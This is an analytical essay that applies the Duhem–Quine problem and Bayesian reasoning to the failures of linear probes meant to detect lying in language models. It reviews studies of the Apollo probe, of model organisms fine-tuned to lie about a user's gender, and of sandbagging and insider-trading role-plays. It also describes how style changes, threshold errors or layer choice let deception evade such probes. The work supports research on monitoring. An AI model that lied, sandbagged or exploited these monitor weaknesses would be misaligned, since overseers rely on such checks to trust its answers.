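OPERA was a particle detector in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, from a beam sent by CERN, a physics laboratory about 730 km away. In September 2011 the OPERA researchers announced that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would. Light takes about 2.4 million nanoseconds to make the trip, so the neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by one part in 40,000, which relativity does not allow.

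Physicists already had reason to doubt the result. In 1987, detectors had caught neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away. If these had been faster than light by the same fraction, they would have arrived about four years before the supernova's light, but they arrived within hours of it. They had far less energy, however, so both results could be right if only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.

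To predict an arrival time from relativity, the researchers had to assume that they knew the distance and the delay in every cable and circuit, that the clocks at both ends agreed, and that their statistical method worked. CERN sent protons into a target in pulses of 10,500 nanoseconds, and any proton in a pulse might have produced a given neutrino, so the researchers used an unusual method. They compared the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of thousands of neutrinos and looked for the time shift that gave the best fit.

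Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, describe many checks of these assumptions:

- Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm, which light covers in 0.7 nanoseconds.
- Germany's national metrology institute took a portable timing device to both sites and found a difference of 2.3 nanoseconds.
- The researchers applied their statistical method to 100 simulated data sets with a known shift, and on average recovered it to within 0.3 nanoseconds.
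- They compared day with night, and summer with spring and autumn, and found no clear difference.
- In October and November 2011 CERN sent bunches of protons only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so that the researchers could match each neutrino to its bunch.

The neutrinos from the short bunches also seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the statistical method as the cause, since the new measurement didn't need it, but not OPERA's clock, which both measurements relied on.

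An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface down to the clock. The OPERA researchers measured its delay in 2006 and confirmed the value with a portable atomic clock in 2007. When they measured it again in December 2011, the delay was about 73 nanoseconds longer. Someone had not connected the fibre properly, so less light reached the receiving circuit, which then took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock therefore ran late by the same amount and stamped each neutrino with too early a time.

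The researchers also found a second fault. An oscillator kept time underground in 0.6-second cycles between signals from the surface, and it ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. By the end of a cycle it had gained 74 nanoseconds, which made neutrinos appear to arrive late. OPERA announced both possible faults on 23 February 2012 and said that one would increase the measured effect and the other would reduce it, according to Symmetry's *faster than light neutrinos explained* (2012).

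With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8. This is consistent with travel at the speed of light. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what the researchers would have measured if they had found only one of the faults.

| Faults corrected | Approximate arrival compared with light |
|---|---|
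| Neither | 60 nanoseconds early |
| Oscillator only | 80 nanoseconds early |
| Fibre only | 13 nanoseconds late |
| Both | 6.5 nanoseconds early |

If they had found the oscillator fault first, correcting it would have made the anomaly worse, and they might have doubted that the oscillator was at fault. If they had found only the fibre fault, the result would have been 13 nanoseconds late, with a combined uncertainty of about 11. That is close enough to the speed of light that they could easily have stopped looking, with the oscillator fault still in place. An investigator who assumes a single fault is likely to stop at the first repair that makes the result look right.

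The strongest evidence about the fibre came from muons, particles produced by cosmic rays and unrelated to CERN. A second detector, LVD, stood about 160 m from OPERA, and a stretch of thin rock in the mountain let some muons pass horizontally through both. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) compared the times that the two detectors gave for 306 of these muons between 2007 and 2012. The difference shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when a technician reconnected the fibre. Either detector could have caused the shift, but LVD's three clocks had stayed synchronised with one another throughout. The muons also showed OPERA's clock drifting by 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second, consistent with the 124 that the researchers had measured on the oscillator.

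This was a severe test in Mayo's sense, since a sound clock would very probably not have produced a shift of that size on those dates. It did not depend on the speed of neutrinos or the distance to CERN, so nobody had to assume relativity to blame the fibre. It also explains why the measurements of 2006 and 2007 did not prevent the error. They were correct when made, but the assumption became false a year later. A probe validated before a model's last round of training could fail in the same way.

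CERN provided another short-bunch beam in May 2012, and OPERA used improved electronics and an additional, independent timing system. A second *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reported that the neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 0.4 (statistical) and 3.0 (systematic).

### Separate tests in the search for the Higgs boson

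Two months later CERN announced the discovery of a new particle that physicists soon accepted as a Higgs boson, the last undetected particle of the Standard Model. Mättig and Stöltzner use this search to show how physicists manage the Duhem–Quine problem. T₁ is the theory with a Higgs boson, and T₂ is a rival without one. With the same auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, T₁ predicts the observed number of events and T₂ predicts too few. As Duhem would point out, a defender of T₂ can replace one assumption, say A₃, with an alternative A₃* that makes T₂ fit the data too. A₃ might be the estimate of how many ordinary collisions look like a Higgs boson, and A₃* a higher estimate.

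The physicists answer that they have already tested A₃ under many conditions, in some cases before they built the accelerator, and that those tests exclude A₃*. They also have to test the stated uncertainties. If they expect 100 look-alike events with a standard deviation of 10, 150 events are five standard deviations too many, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery. If the true standard deviation is 25, the excess is only two standard deviations.

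Mättig and Stöltzner also stress that both theories are tested against the same data from the same apparatus, which considerably weakens Duhem's objection. Sharing data and apparatus protects a comparison less than they suggest. In OPERA, physicists who believed the anomaly and those who doubted it relied on the same fibre, and the fault in it favoured one side. The protection comes from the separate tests, which work only for assumptions that somebody has thought to test and has tested recently enough.

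They concede in a footnote that cables and switches can be faulty, but say that such faults are not the kind of victory believers in global underdetermination would want. This is a fair reply to Quine, but for someone relying on a measurement, a faulty cable can do as much damage as a false theory.

### Auxiliary assumptions as tools

Dethier argues in *How to do things with theory* that asking which auxiliary assumption is false is usually the wrong question, because scientists knowingly use false assumptions in good tests. To compare Newton's theory of gravity with Huygens's, they measured gravity in different parts of the world using pendulums and the equation a = 4π²l/T², where a is the acceleration due to gravity, l the pendulum's length and T the time of a full swing. The equation is false because it leaves out the width of the swing. For a swing of 2° to each side, it understates gravity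 by about 0.015%, which hardly matters when gravity differs by about 0.5% between the equator and the poles. For a swing of 30°, the error is over 3%, enough to hide that difference, so the experimenters kept the swings small.

In Dethier's second case, biologists suspect that individuals with two different versions of a gene survive better than those with two copies of the same version, as happens with sickle-cell anaemia. To test this, they use the Hardy–Weinberg model, which assumes an infinite population and no natural selection. If each version makes up half of the gene's copies in the population, the model predicts that 50% of individuals will have one of each, so a count of 60% is evidence of an advantage. If the biologists' hypothesis is true, the assumption of no selection must be false, and the test works because selection would make the count differ from the prediction.

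Dethier concludes that auxiliary assumptions are more like thermometers than premises. A thermometer is reliable or unreliable for a particular job in particular conditions, rather than true or false, and one that always reads 20 degrees too high is still useful to someone who knows this. OPERA's oscillator was adequate for assigning a neutrino to a 10,500-nanosecond pulse, but not for detecting a difference of 60 nanoseconds.

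To blame an assumption for a failed test, an investigator therefore has to show that it was too far from the truth for that particular test, not merely that it was false. Every large set of labels contains some errors, but three wrong labels in a thousand don't explain a large fall in a probe's AUROC. Tools can also fail in combination, as when a threshold that suits one set of scores is applied to a new data set in which all the scores are lower.

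The Duhem–Quine problem remains on Dethier's view, because "this equation is accurate enough here" is itself a claim that can be false, and a failed prediction still doesn't show which claim of that kind to reject. Dethier accepts that a test depends on many tools at once, but he thinks researchers can separate them better in some cases than in others. They can check a tool on its own if they can use it for the same task elsewhere, or if another tool can do its job. The OPERA researchers could do both, by timing muons with the suspect clock and by measuring the fibre's delay with a portable clock. Researchers who can do neither can judge only the whole group of tools together. If their only sign that an instrument works is that it gives the expected answer, they face what sociologists call the experimenters' regress.

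## Can probabilities divide the blame?

Researchers who can only test a group of assumptions together may still trust some of them more than others. Bayesians treat this trust as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. They hold that how much a failed prediction counts against an assumption depends partly on how probable the assumption was beforehand.

### Deriving the formula

Let h be the claim under test and a the auxiliary assumptions behind it. P(h) is the probability of h before the test, and P(a|h) is the probability of a if h is true. Suppose the prediction fails, and all we learn from the failure is that h and a are not both true. The new probability of h is then the probability that h is true and a is false, divided by the probability that the two are not both true. The first of these is P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) and the second is 1 − P(h and a), so:

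> P(h | not both h and a) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(h and a))

Suppose h starts at 0.9 and a at 0.6, and they are independent, so learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both are true is 0.54, so the probability that at least one is false is 0.46. After the failure, the probability of h falls to 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.78, and the probability of a falls to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or about 0.13.

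The less trusted assumption loses more because the failure multiplies each assumption's chance of being false by the same factor, and its chance was larger to begin with. The failure rules out only the case in which h and a are both true, so every case in which at least one is false remains possible. The probabilities of these remaining cases have to add up to 1 again, so they all grow by a factor of 1/0.46, or about 2.2. The chance that h is false rises from 10% to 22%, and the chance that a is false rises from 40% to 87%.

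### The motion of the Moon

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returned to a case he had first analysed in 1979. Observations showed the Moon slowly speeding up. Laplace's calculation of the effect from Newton's theory matched them and looked like a triumph. Then Adams found a mathematical error in Laplace's work, and the corrected prediction no longer matched. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment for Newton's theory. They gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter, since the Moon appears to speed up if the Earth's rotation slows.

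Dorling wanted to know whether this reaction was rational or just loyalty to Newton. He guessed that a typical astronomer would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. These are the numbers in the example above, so the formula would reduce the theory's probability to 0.78. But the formula uses only the fact that the two were not both true, and the astronomers also knew how fast the Moon was speeding up. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory explained this as poorly as Newton's did. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to the rivals went to theories that predicted such an effect. The observation was therefore 50 times more probable if the auxiliary assumption was false than if it was true and Newton's theory was false.

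| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Probability before | Relative probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 50 | 18 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 50 | 2 |

The products add up to 20.06. The observation rules out the top row, and Newton's theory is true in only one of the other three, the row with a product of 18. The theory's new probability is therefore 18/20.06, or 0.897, and the auxiliary assumption's is 0.06/20.06, or 0.003. The theory's probability barely falls, and nearly all the blame goes to the auxiliary assumption.

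Dorling also tried other starting probabilities. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the auxiliary assumption falls to 0.067. So the less trusted assumption does not always lose more once the calculation includes the details of the observation. Dorling concluded that the starting probabilities matter far less than how well the alternatives to each assumption explain what happened. He contrasted Newton with Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Living standards rose, as almost any rival theory would have led people to expect, so the failed prediction damaged Marx's theory itself.

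A lie-detecting probe is often closer to Marx's position than to Newton's. Suppose a probe misses lies that a model tells without a deceptive system prompt. A plausible rival explanation, that the probe detects the prompt instead of the lie, is already available and predicts exactly this result.

### Six assumptions behind a probe

The claim that a linear probe detects lying rests on at least six assumptions. The fourth is that what the probe learned in training carries over to new cases. Suppose a researcher gives this assumption a probability of 0.70 and each of the other five 0.95. Suppose also that the six are independent and that the test fails exactly when at least one is false. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate what a failure would imply for someone who held them.

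The probability that the other five are all true is 0.95⁵, or 0.774. The probability that all six are true is 0.70 × 0.774, or 0.542, so the test has a 0.458 chance of failing. Taking assumption 4 as h and the other five together as a, the formula gives:

> 0.70 × (1 − 0.774) / 0.458 = 0.35

Each of the other assumptions had a 5% chance of being false, which rises to 0.05/0.458, or about 11%.

The probability that only assumption 4 is false is 0.30 × 0.774 = 0.232. The probability that assumption 4 is true and exactly one of the other five is false is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ × 0.70 = 0.143. These sum to 0.375, and dividing by 0.458 gives a chance of about 82% that the failure has a single cause.

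The results change if the researcher trusts the other five assumptions less. With a probability of 0.80 each, the chance that all five are true is only 0.328, and the test has a 0.771 chance of failing. Repeating the same steps gives the right-hand column of the table.

| After the failure | Other five at 0.95 each | Other five at 0.80 each |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that assumption 4 is true | 0.35 | 0.61 |
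| Chance that any given one of the others is false | 11% | 26% |
| Chance that exactly one of the six is false | 82% | 50% |
| Chance that assumption 4 is the only false one | 51% | 13% |

The probability of assumption 4 falls less in the right-hand column because the researcher half expected the test to fail anyway. Assumption 4 is still the most likely of the six to be false, at 39%, but an investigator who found it false and stopped there would probably have missed another false assumption. Six assumptions can be false in 63 combinations, and assurance engineers have methods for searching these combinations directly.

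### How much of the change does the formula capture?

Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the Duhem–Quine problem has no solution. In Dorling's example, for instance, the division of blame depends mostly on the factor of 50. Someone who doubts that evidence can show where the error lies has little reason to accept that factor.

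Strevens proposed using the formula at the start of this section instead. An observation can change the probability of a claim in several ways, one of which is by showing that the claim and its auxiliary assumptions are not all true. He claimed that the formula isolates this part of the change, which is the part the Duhem–Quine problem is about. In the Moon example, the formula lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78. The other information in the observation then raises it to 0.897 and lowers the probability of the auxiliary assumption from 0.13 to 0.003.

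Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005) that this treatment depends on a much stronger idealisation than it appears to. The formula gives the whole change in the probability of h only if the observation is exactly as probable when h is true and a is false as when h is false. The Moon example does not meet this condition. On the table's scale, the observation's relative probability is 50 if Newton's theory is true and the auxiliary assumption false, but averages only 20.6 if Newton's theory is false.

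In a reply the same year, Strevens said that Fitelson and Waterman had misunderstood his aim. He had meant only that the formula separates one part of the change from the rest, not that it usually gives the whole change. This is a good defence of the formula as an analysis of Duhem's problem, but it is less help to an investigator, who has to act on the whole change.

The full result of a failed test can make h more probable. The formula never does this, because the failure alone can only make h less probable. Dorling describes the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The expected effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still counted the result strongly in favour of the theory, since without such currents they would have had no reason to expect anything like it. Similarly,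 if researchers predict that a probe will have an AUROC of 0.95 on a large new test set and it has 0.85, their prediction has failed. But a probe that had learned nothing relevant would have scored about 0.5, so the result may leave them more confident that the probe detects something about lying.

### Whose probabilities?

Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, asks how probable Newton's theory is if there are seven planets. Nobody can answer this by counting. A Bayesian can treat the answer as a personal degree of belief, but Sober replies that the resulting solution "lacks normative force". An astronomer can use it to work out what follows from her own opinions, but it gives nobody else a reason to share them.

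Mayo (1996) makes a similar complaint in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, a chapter of her book on error. If astronomers had held all of Dorling's beliefs with the theory and the auxiliary assumption swapped, the same arithmetic would have left Newton's theory with a probability of 0.003. They would have had to swap both the starting probabilities and the beliefs about how well each alternative explains the observation, since Dorling showed that swapping only the starting probabilities still leaves most of the blame on the auxiliary assumption.

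Mayo also thinks the evidence does not justify the figure of 0.003. If astronomers had only weak evidence for the auxiliary assumption, they could not blame Newton's theory for the failure, but that alone would not be good evidence that the assumption was false. In her view, they needed to test the assumption separately, whatever they thought of Newton's theory.

The objection is weaker where assumptions have a track record. If 70 of 100 similar probes had carried over to new kinds of lies, 0.70 would be a reasonable starting probability for the next one, although people could still disagree about which probes are similar. A researcher can also try a range of starting probabilities and see which conclusions hold, as Dorling did. In the probe example, assumption 4 remains the best place to start looking whether the other five assumptions each start at 0.95 or 0.80. The conclusion that only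 one assumption was false does not hold across that range, because its probability drops from 82% at 0.95 to 50% at 0.80.

### A medical test without prior probabilities

Sober's own approach uses only likelihoods, meaning how probable the observed result is under each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary assumption. It leaves out prior probabilities, the ones people hold before the test. In his example, Newman takes a tuberculosis test, but nobody knows whether a company in Madison or one in Middleton made the kit. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people with tuberculosis and 1,000 without. The table gives the chance of a positive result.

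| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Together, the assumptions that Newman is healthy and that the kit came from Madison give a negative result a probability of 0.998. A positive result is about 500 times more probable if Newman has tuberculosis than if he does not when the kit is from Madison, and about 200 times when it is from Middleton, so it is strong evidence of tuberculosis whichever kit was used. It is only weak evidence about which kit was used. If Newman has tuberculosis, a positive result is 1.007 times as probable with the Madison kit as with the Middleton kit, and if he does not, it is 2.5 times as probable with the Middleton kit. Sober concludes that evidence against two assumptions taken together can bear very differently on each of them, and that showing this requires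 no prior probabilities.

The companies' error rates are only estimates, so Sober also asks whether a surprising result should make us revise them. If Newman is healthy, the Madison kit has now given 3 false positives in 1,001 healthy people instead of 2 in 1,000. This barely matters, because Newman is one person added to 2,000. If the company had tried the kit on only 20 people, we would have learned much more about the kit from his result.

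This reasoning assumes that the kit's error rates are the same for everyone who takes the test, an assumption Sober acknowledges is open to revision. In lie detection, this assumption is often the one in doubt. Even if researchers precisely measure a probe's error rates on thousands of lies about geography, they may learn little about its error rates on sycophantic lies.

The method also needs alternatives specific enough to say how probable the result would be. "Newman does not have tuberculosis" is specific enough once we know the kit, but "The probe does not detect lying" is too broad, because it covers probes that detect the system prompt, probes that detect true statements and probes that detect nothing. To calculate a single likelihood for it, a researcher would have to decide how probable each of these is, which brings back the problem with prior probabilities. Sober accepts this limit.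 He also thinks that scientists can't use likelihoods to decide whether to look for a new theory or a new auxiliary assumption, only to compare the alternatives once somebody has thought of them.

Even with specific alternatives, likelihoods may fail to distinguish between possible faults. Suppose researchers expect a probe to have an AUROC of 0.9 and it has 0.1, so it nearly always ranks honest answers above lies. Someone may have reversed the sign of the probe's scores or swapped the labels for lies and honest answers. Either mistake alone would produce 0.1, while both together would produce 0.9. The result therefore rules out both mistakes together, as well as no mistake at all, but supports each single mistake equally. Rerunning the test on the same data would not help, but reading a few of the labelled answers would show which mistake was made. Sober regards such cases as exceptions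 in science.

### Dependence, noise and unlisted assumptions

The calculation treated the six assumptions as independent, but a probe that violates assumption 3, by tracking the system prompt instead of honesty, will probably violate assumption 4 too. Suppose only these two assumptions are in doubt. Assumption 3 has probability 0.80, and assumption 4 has probability 0.85 if assumption 3 is true and 0.10 if it is false. The overall probability of assumption 4 is still 0.70.

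The probability that both assumptions are true is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the test has a 0.32 chance of failing. The probability that both are false is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, so after a failure, the chance that both are false is 0.18/0.32, or 56%. If the two were independent, with the same separate probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, it would be 14%. The formula allows for dependence through P(a|h), but somebody has to estimate P(a|h). Counting false assumptions can also mislead here, because a single mistake in choosing the training data may have made both false.

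A true claim can also fail a noisy test. Suppose the test set is so small that the test fails 10% of the time even when all six independent assumptions are true. The chance of a failure is now 0.458 + 0.10 × 0.542, or 0.513. After a failure, the probability of assumption 4 falls to 0.41 instead of 0.35, and there is an 11% chance that all six assumptions are true and the test failed by chance. If a second test with fresh examples also fails, that 11% drops to about 1%.

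When a test is noisy, the failure is improbable if the assumptions are true, but it no longer contradicts them. Even a probe that works well will occasionally do badly on a small test set. Sober rejects the rule that scientists should give up a hypothesis whenever they observe something it made very improbable. They have to ask whether some alternative makes the result more probable.

An assumption that nobody listed causes a problem that is harder to fix. The original calculation leaves it out and divides all the blame among the six listed assumptions, even if they are all true. A researcher could add a seventh assumption, that nothing else is wrong, and give it a probability of 0.90. If the test is not noisy, the first failure then leads to the same figures as before, with assumption 4 at 0.41 and an 11% chance that all six listed assumptions are true. But repeating the test doesn't reduce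 that 11% if the hidden fault affects every repetition, as a mistake in the threshold code would.

The figure of 0.90 is also little more than a guess. Bayesians call all the hypotheses that nobody has yet considered the "catchall", and Mayo points out that Dorling's 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, known and unknown. She quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote that to say how probable evidence is under the catchall, "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". An investigator of a failed probe has a smaller version of this problem, because she has to estimate how probable the failure would be if its cause were something she has not thought of.

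## When has a probe's failure been traced to one fault?

Researchers can sometimes change one assumption, leave everything else alone and repeat the test, instead of estimating how probable each assumption was. The new result may show whether the changed assumption was at fault. The clearest example in lie detection is the threshold of the Apollo probe.

### The Apollo probe's threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced the probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as the model processed simple facts with the last few words removed. A system prompt before each fact encouraged either honesty or deception.

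They tested the probe on very different material. In one test the model had a chance to lie in a short role-play. In two others it played a trader who had used inside information, and had to report the trade or confirm that it had used no such information. In another it was instructed to underperform on certain tasks. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that 1% of ordinary answers were supposed to exceed, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers.

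Cooney and colleagues repeated the work for *Did you lie?* and found that the released code had set this threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the average scores of whole answers. Averages usually vary less than single scores, so a threshold meant for tokens would normally be too strict for answers. This one was too lenient, and correcting it reduced the share of role-play lies the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%. Short answers with high averages or a few extreme tokens in longer answers could have caused this. Cooney and colleagues remark that one might not have expected the discrepancy to matter much.

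They could reproduce the published figure only by copying the code's calculation. Since the figure depended on which of the two calculations they used, they had good evidence that this one fault explained the difference.

The fault had produced a successful result, a detection rate of 96%, so nobody had reason to doubt the threshold, although the code was public the whole time. The prediction that eventually failed was that anyone who followed the paper's description would get its result.

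The correction affects only figures that depend on the threshold, so the AUROC values are unchanged. The 73.2% figure also depends on how the probe is set up. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught. Apollo Research does not appear to have published a reply, but Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, who helped develop the probe, for discussions and feedback.

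Even a correctly calculated threshold rests on the further assumption that honest answers in the test resemble the ordinary answers used to set it. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost*, tested the Apollo probe on five data sets. They report an average AUROC of 0.94, with 97% of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false positive rate. The 1% refers to separate control answers. If it also held for the honest answers in the test data, the probe would rank the lie above the honest answer in at least 0.97 × 0.99, or 96%, of pairs, and the AUROC would be at least 0.96. With an AUROC of only 0.94, the probe must have flagged at least 3% of those honest answers. Someone who uses such a probe to monitor traders should therefore expect more than 1% false alarms.

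### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues also investigated why probes that detect prompted lies do badly on model organisms. In their set of prompted lies, Varied Deception, a model answers trivia questions under one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or 64 encouraging lies. Their 13 organisms are versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine word endings in French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

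To make an organism, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses to it, and had another model edit them slightly. They then removed the prompt and trained the model further on the edited responses (fine-tuned it) until it showed the behaviour unprompted. They trained new probes for each organism, so the poor results aren't due to old probes no longer fitting the fine-tuned model.

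Trivia lies and the organisms' lies differ in subject and in how the model came to tell them. To separate these two differences, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender prompts to a Qwen model they had not fine-tuned. They compared the Apollo probe with their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied.

| Test | Apollo: balanced accuracy | Apollo: AUROC | Did-You-Lie: balanced accuracy | Did-You-Lie: AUROC |
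|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies about trivia (median) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Prompted lies about the user's gender | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| All trained organisms (median) | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe fails on the gender lies even without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning isn't needed to explain its failure. The Did-You-Lie probe does well on the prompted version but poorly on the trained organisms, which makes fine-tuning a plausible cause of its failure.

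Another possible explanation for the Apollo probe's result is that the probe had mostly learned to recognise prompts that encourage deception. Such a probe would do well on Varied Deception, where honest answers and lies follow different system prompts. It would do badly on the gender test, where the model lies about the user's gender and answers honestly about other things, such as the user's age, under the same prompt. The Apollo probe showed this pattern. The Did-You-Lie probe must have detected something more, because it separated lies from honest answers under a single prompt.

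In their main text, Cooney and colleagues say the drop in the Did-You-Lie probe's performance is consistent with fine-tuning as the cause, but in an appendix they attribute it to fine-tuning outright. The evidence supports only the weaker claim. The control covers one of three kinds of organism, on one model. Making an organism also both altered the model and removed the prompt instructing it to deny. Putting that prompt back into the fine-tuned model's conversations would help to separate the effects of the two changes. The organisms also may not believe what they deny, in which case the labels would be wrong.

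The threshold also accounts for part of the Apollo probe's drop. On the trained organisms, both probes have an AUROC of 0.75, but balanced accuracy is 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe and only 0.52 for the Apollo probe. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold at that AUROC gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. On this rough estimate, worse ranking explains about half of the Apollo probe's fall from 0.85 to 0.52, and a threshold that no longer fits the scores explains the other half.

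### A change of style

A probe can also fail when only the model's writing style changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to give a false answer. On new questions of the same kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

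Kumar then added to both instructions a request for one of eight styles, such as pirate talk, poetry or sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the smallest model, 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.61 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the largest. Kumar's explanation is that the probes had learned superficial features of the plain answers, and that larger models erase those features because they follow style requests more faithfully.

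To test this, Kumar trained new probes on plain answers and four of the styles. On the four styles left out of training, the probes' average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest model. Kumar concludes that the failure was entirely due to narrow training data.

For the largest model, however, the second experiment also used a different layer. Kumar acknowledges this limitation but notes that the new probes with and without varied training both read the new layer, so they can be compared fairly. That comparison suggests a different explanation for what solved the problem.

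| Probe on the largest model | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Plain training data, layer 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain data and four styles, layer 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery happened before any varied training, which accounts for 0.062 of the total improvement of 0.498, or about an eighth. On these figures, the probe is more likely to have failed because it read the wrong layer than because of its training data.

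But the change of layer may not explain the higher score either. Without varied training, the 4-billion model's average on the same four styles also rose, from 0.778 in the first experiment to 0.916 in the second, and Kumar reports no change of layer for that model. Some other difference between the experiments may have raised both models' scores. Running the original layer-27 probe on the answers from the second experiment would show whether the layer or something else was responsible.

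Every probe beyond the first 30% of layers had an AUROC above 0.996 on plain answers, so the ordinary validation test gave no reason to choose the better layer, 34, over layer 27.

Kumar had more success ruling out another explanation, that the probes detect how uncertain a model is about its next token. Lying might raise this uncertainty, much as it is thought to take people more effort. Kumar removed the part of the activations that varies with this uncertainty, and no probe's AUROC fell by more than 0.004. The remaining activations were therefore enough to separate the two sets of answers.

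### Scores below one half

When Kumar tested probes on kinds of deception absent from their training data, some had an AUROC far below the chance level of 0.5. The largest model's probe for false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on a set of answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. This means that in about 85% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer, the probe gave the honest answer the higher deception score. With about 400 test answers, chance alone would rarely move the AUROC more than 0.06 from 0.5.

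A probe that scores far below 0.5 has detected something that separates lies from honest answers, but the relationship is reversed in the test data. Suppose lies are shorter than honest answers in the training data and longer in the test data. A probe that had learned to detect short answers would do well on the training data and score far below 0.5 on the test data. Reversing its outputs would turn a score of 0.147 into 0.853, but a user would need labelled examples of the new lies to know that the outputs needed reversing.

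A badly chosen layer might explain poor transfer between kinds of deception, so Kumar retrained each probe at the layer that worked best for the kind of deception it would be tested on. The average AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.663 in the 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the largest. Kumar concludes that the choice of layer did not cause the poor transfer, and that the models represent different kinds of deception in different ways.

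The starting figures in this check don't match the results it was supposed to explain. The check starts from 0.711 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.602 for the largest, but averaging the six published transfer scores for each model gives 0.575 and 0.418. These gaps are several times larger than the changes Kumar measured. Until somebody explains them, the check is weak evidence that the layers didn't cause the failure.

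Kumar also rejects the idea that a single direction in the activations could represent deception, because probes limited to one direction had an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. But every linear probe measures activations along a single direction, defined by its weights, and Kumar's full linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the same kind of data. The weaker probes used the direction in which the activations vary most, which may not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. The poor transfer is better evidence that no one direction works for every kind of deception.

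*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) explains poor transfer differently. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's answers in the Apollo role-plays and tested it on the insider-trading and underperformance tasks. They also broke the activations down into principal components, the directions in which the activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. Among the first 100, they looked for a small set on which a probe trained only on role-plays would work elsewhere.

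One method repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on labelled examples from the new task. These examples guided only the choice of components, and the probe's weights still came from the role-plays. The other method used no examples from the new task. It used a language model to judge, from role-play answers with high and low values of each component, whether that component was likely to help detect deception elsewhere.

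| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC on reporting a trade | AUROC on underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-plays, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-plays, 19 components that a language model picked | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-plays, components picked with labelled examples of the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new task itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The bottom row shows that a linear probe could read the relevant information in both tasks. The row above it shows that the role-plays contained enough information to weight the right components. Yoo and Skapars conclude that the original probe failed because it relied on features specific to the role-plays. The components that their role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set of activations.

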